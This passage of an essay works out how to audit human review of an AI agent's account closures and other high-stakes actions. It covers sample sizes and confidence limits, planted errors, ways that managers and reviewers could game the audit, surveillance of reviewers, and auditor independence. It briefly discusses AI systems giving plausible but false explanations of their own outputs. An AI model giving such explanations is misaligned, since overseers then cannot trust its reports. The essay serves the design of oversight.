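At ten minutes per case, one person can decide 30 account closures in a five-hour day. The marketplace could set that as each reviewer's limit, but it also needs a rule for days when more cases arrive. For public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming a decision in the applicant's favor when reviewers can't keep up. The marketplace could leave an account open until someone has considered the case. That would be risky if the seller is defrauding people, so it might allow a short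 freeze and require a person to decide within a day. But a freeze is itself a serious action, and Uber's fine in the Netherlands was partly for temporary deactivations that no human had reviewed.

### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose the auditor draws 300 approvals at random and has an expert decide each case again, and the expert finds no wrong approvals. If the true share of wrong approvals is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, we find the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

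*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 cases this gives 0.99%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of approvals are wrong. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same result.

If the expert finds one wrong approval in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and if the expert finds five, it rises to about 3.5%. The total number of approvals hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. A company with a million actions a month needs a sample of 300 cases, the same number as a company with 10,000.

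The auditor has to sample each kind of action separately. If the company drew 300 cases at random from all 10,000 actions, only about 15 would be account closures or frozen payouts. Even if the auditor found no mistakes in those 15, as many as 18% of such actions could be wrong. The auditor should instead draw 300 from the quarter's 1,500 high-stakes actions. If none of those 300 were wrong, about 15 of the 1,500 still could be.

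A 1% limit may be acceptable for removed listings but would be alarming for deleted databases. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 clean cases. For the rarest and most harmful actions, it would be simpler to have a second person check each one before it takes effect.

The audit also needs planted errors, because the 300 cases are much weaker evidence about the reviewers than about the outcomes. Suppose the agent is wrong in 0.5% of cases and the reviewers approve everything without looking. There is still a 22% chance that a sample of 300 contains no mistakes, in which case the company would pass with no real review. If the agent were wrong in only 0.1% of cases, the chance of passing would be about three in four.

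The expert can make mistakes too. If the expert catches only 80% of wrong approvals, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the rate of wrong approvals at about 1.2% instead of 1%. Experts are likely to miss more if they know what the agent recommended, so they should decide each case from the original material before seeing the recommendation, the approval or the reason.

### Gaming, cost and surveillance

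Reviewers and managers will adapt to whatever the auditor measures, but satisfying several measures at once is harder. A reviewer who only waits out a timer will still miss planted errors, and a reviewer who refuses actions at random will have trouble naming a fact that justifies the refusal.

Managers can game the audit more effectively than reviewers can, because managers control the records. They could move difficult actions into the category that nobody reviews, or warn reviewers when planted errors are coming. To limit this, the auditor should choose the sample, check how the company sorted the actions, and plant the errors without telling managers when.

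The audit itself takes little time compared with the regular reviews. If the second look takes 15 minutes for a high-stakes action and five for a removed listing or refused refund, checking 300 of each takes 100 hours a quarter, while the regular reviews take about 669. Caputo argues that auditing AI will work only if its cost grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems, and concedes that the dossier fails otherwise. Sampling passes a similar test because the sample stays the same size as the volume grows, but reviewing individual cases fails it because twice as many account closures take twice as many hours. A company that can't staff those hours should have its agent propose fewer closures.

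Reviewers have good reason to object to surveillance. A system that records every file they open, how long they read and how many planted errors they miss could make them anxious and defensive, and managers could use it to get rid of people they dislike. The company can limit the logs to the approval software, leaving out webcams and keystrokes, and replace names with codes before the auditor sees the logs. It should also show reviewers their own results first. Since each reviewer gets only a few planted errors, a bad result should lead to more testing or a smaller workload before discipline.

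Good records can also protect reviewers. When an AI system's mistake harms someone, the company may blame the employee who approved it, much as Detroit's police chief blamed his officers. That employee has a much better defense if records show that they had only 40 seconds for the case and never received the crucial document.

### Reasons written by AI

Requiring a written reason has a serious weakness, because a reviewer can ask a chatbot to write one. The chatbot's reason may be specific and accurate, and may even pass the matching test. A ban on AI help would be hard to enforce and would also hurt people who use AI to improve their grammar.

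Caputo discusses the related problem of AI systems that give plausible but false explanations of their own outputs. The proposed remedies are to make explanations cite specific evidence, check the citations against the record, and test whether the factor an explanation calls decisive changes the system's behavior in similar cases. The first two can be applied to any stated reason, whoever wrote it. They show whether the reason is consistent with the record, but not whether the reviewer thought of it.

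The company could learn more by sometimes hiding the agent's recommendation. In 25 of the 500 high-stakes cases each month, the reviewer would decide from the file alone before seeing what the agent proposed. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite research in which people were less influenced by a system's errors when they made their own judgment first. If a reviewer agrees with the agent 99% of the time when its recommendation is visible but only 85% when it is hidden, the recommendation is clearly influencing the decisions. That influence may be good if the agent detects things the reviewer misses, so an expert would have to decide who was right when they differed. A determined reviewer could still give the file to another chatbot, but this takes more effort than clicking "accept".

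### Who should do the audit

The budget office's memorandum accepts a reviewer from inside the agency who did not help develop the system. Caputo considers internal auditors necessary but not sufficient, because they may lack independence or share the blind spots of the people they check. Caputo therefore proposes adding outside government auditors, such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, and a central body for the systems with the greatest impact.

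Doctronic's early results suggest that its AI generally agreed with doctors, but the doctors who reviewed the cases were the company's own, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The results may still be right, but the use of in-house reviewers is a good reason for the independent review that the state has begun.

The marketplace would presumably pay for its own audit, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. It would help if the auditor reported to the board instead of the managers who run the agent. It would also help if both sides agreed in writing on what counts as a wrong approval before anyone looked at the cases. Otherwise the marketplace could reclassify each mistake as a reasonable difference of opinion.

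It would be cheaper for the company's own staff to do most of the audit and for an outsider to repeat part of it. Suppose the internal auditors pass 300 cases, and the outsider picks 60 of them at random and decides them again. If the internal auditors had wrongly passed 5% of the 300, the outsider's 60 would include at least one of those mistakes about 95% of the time.
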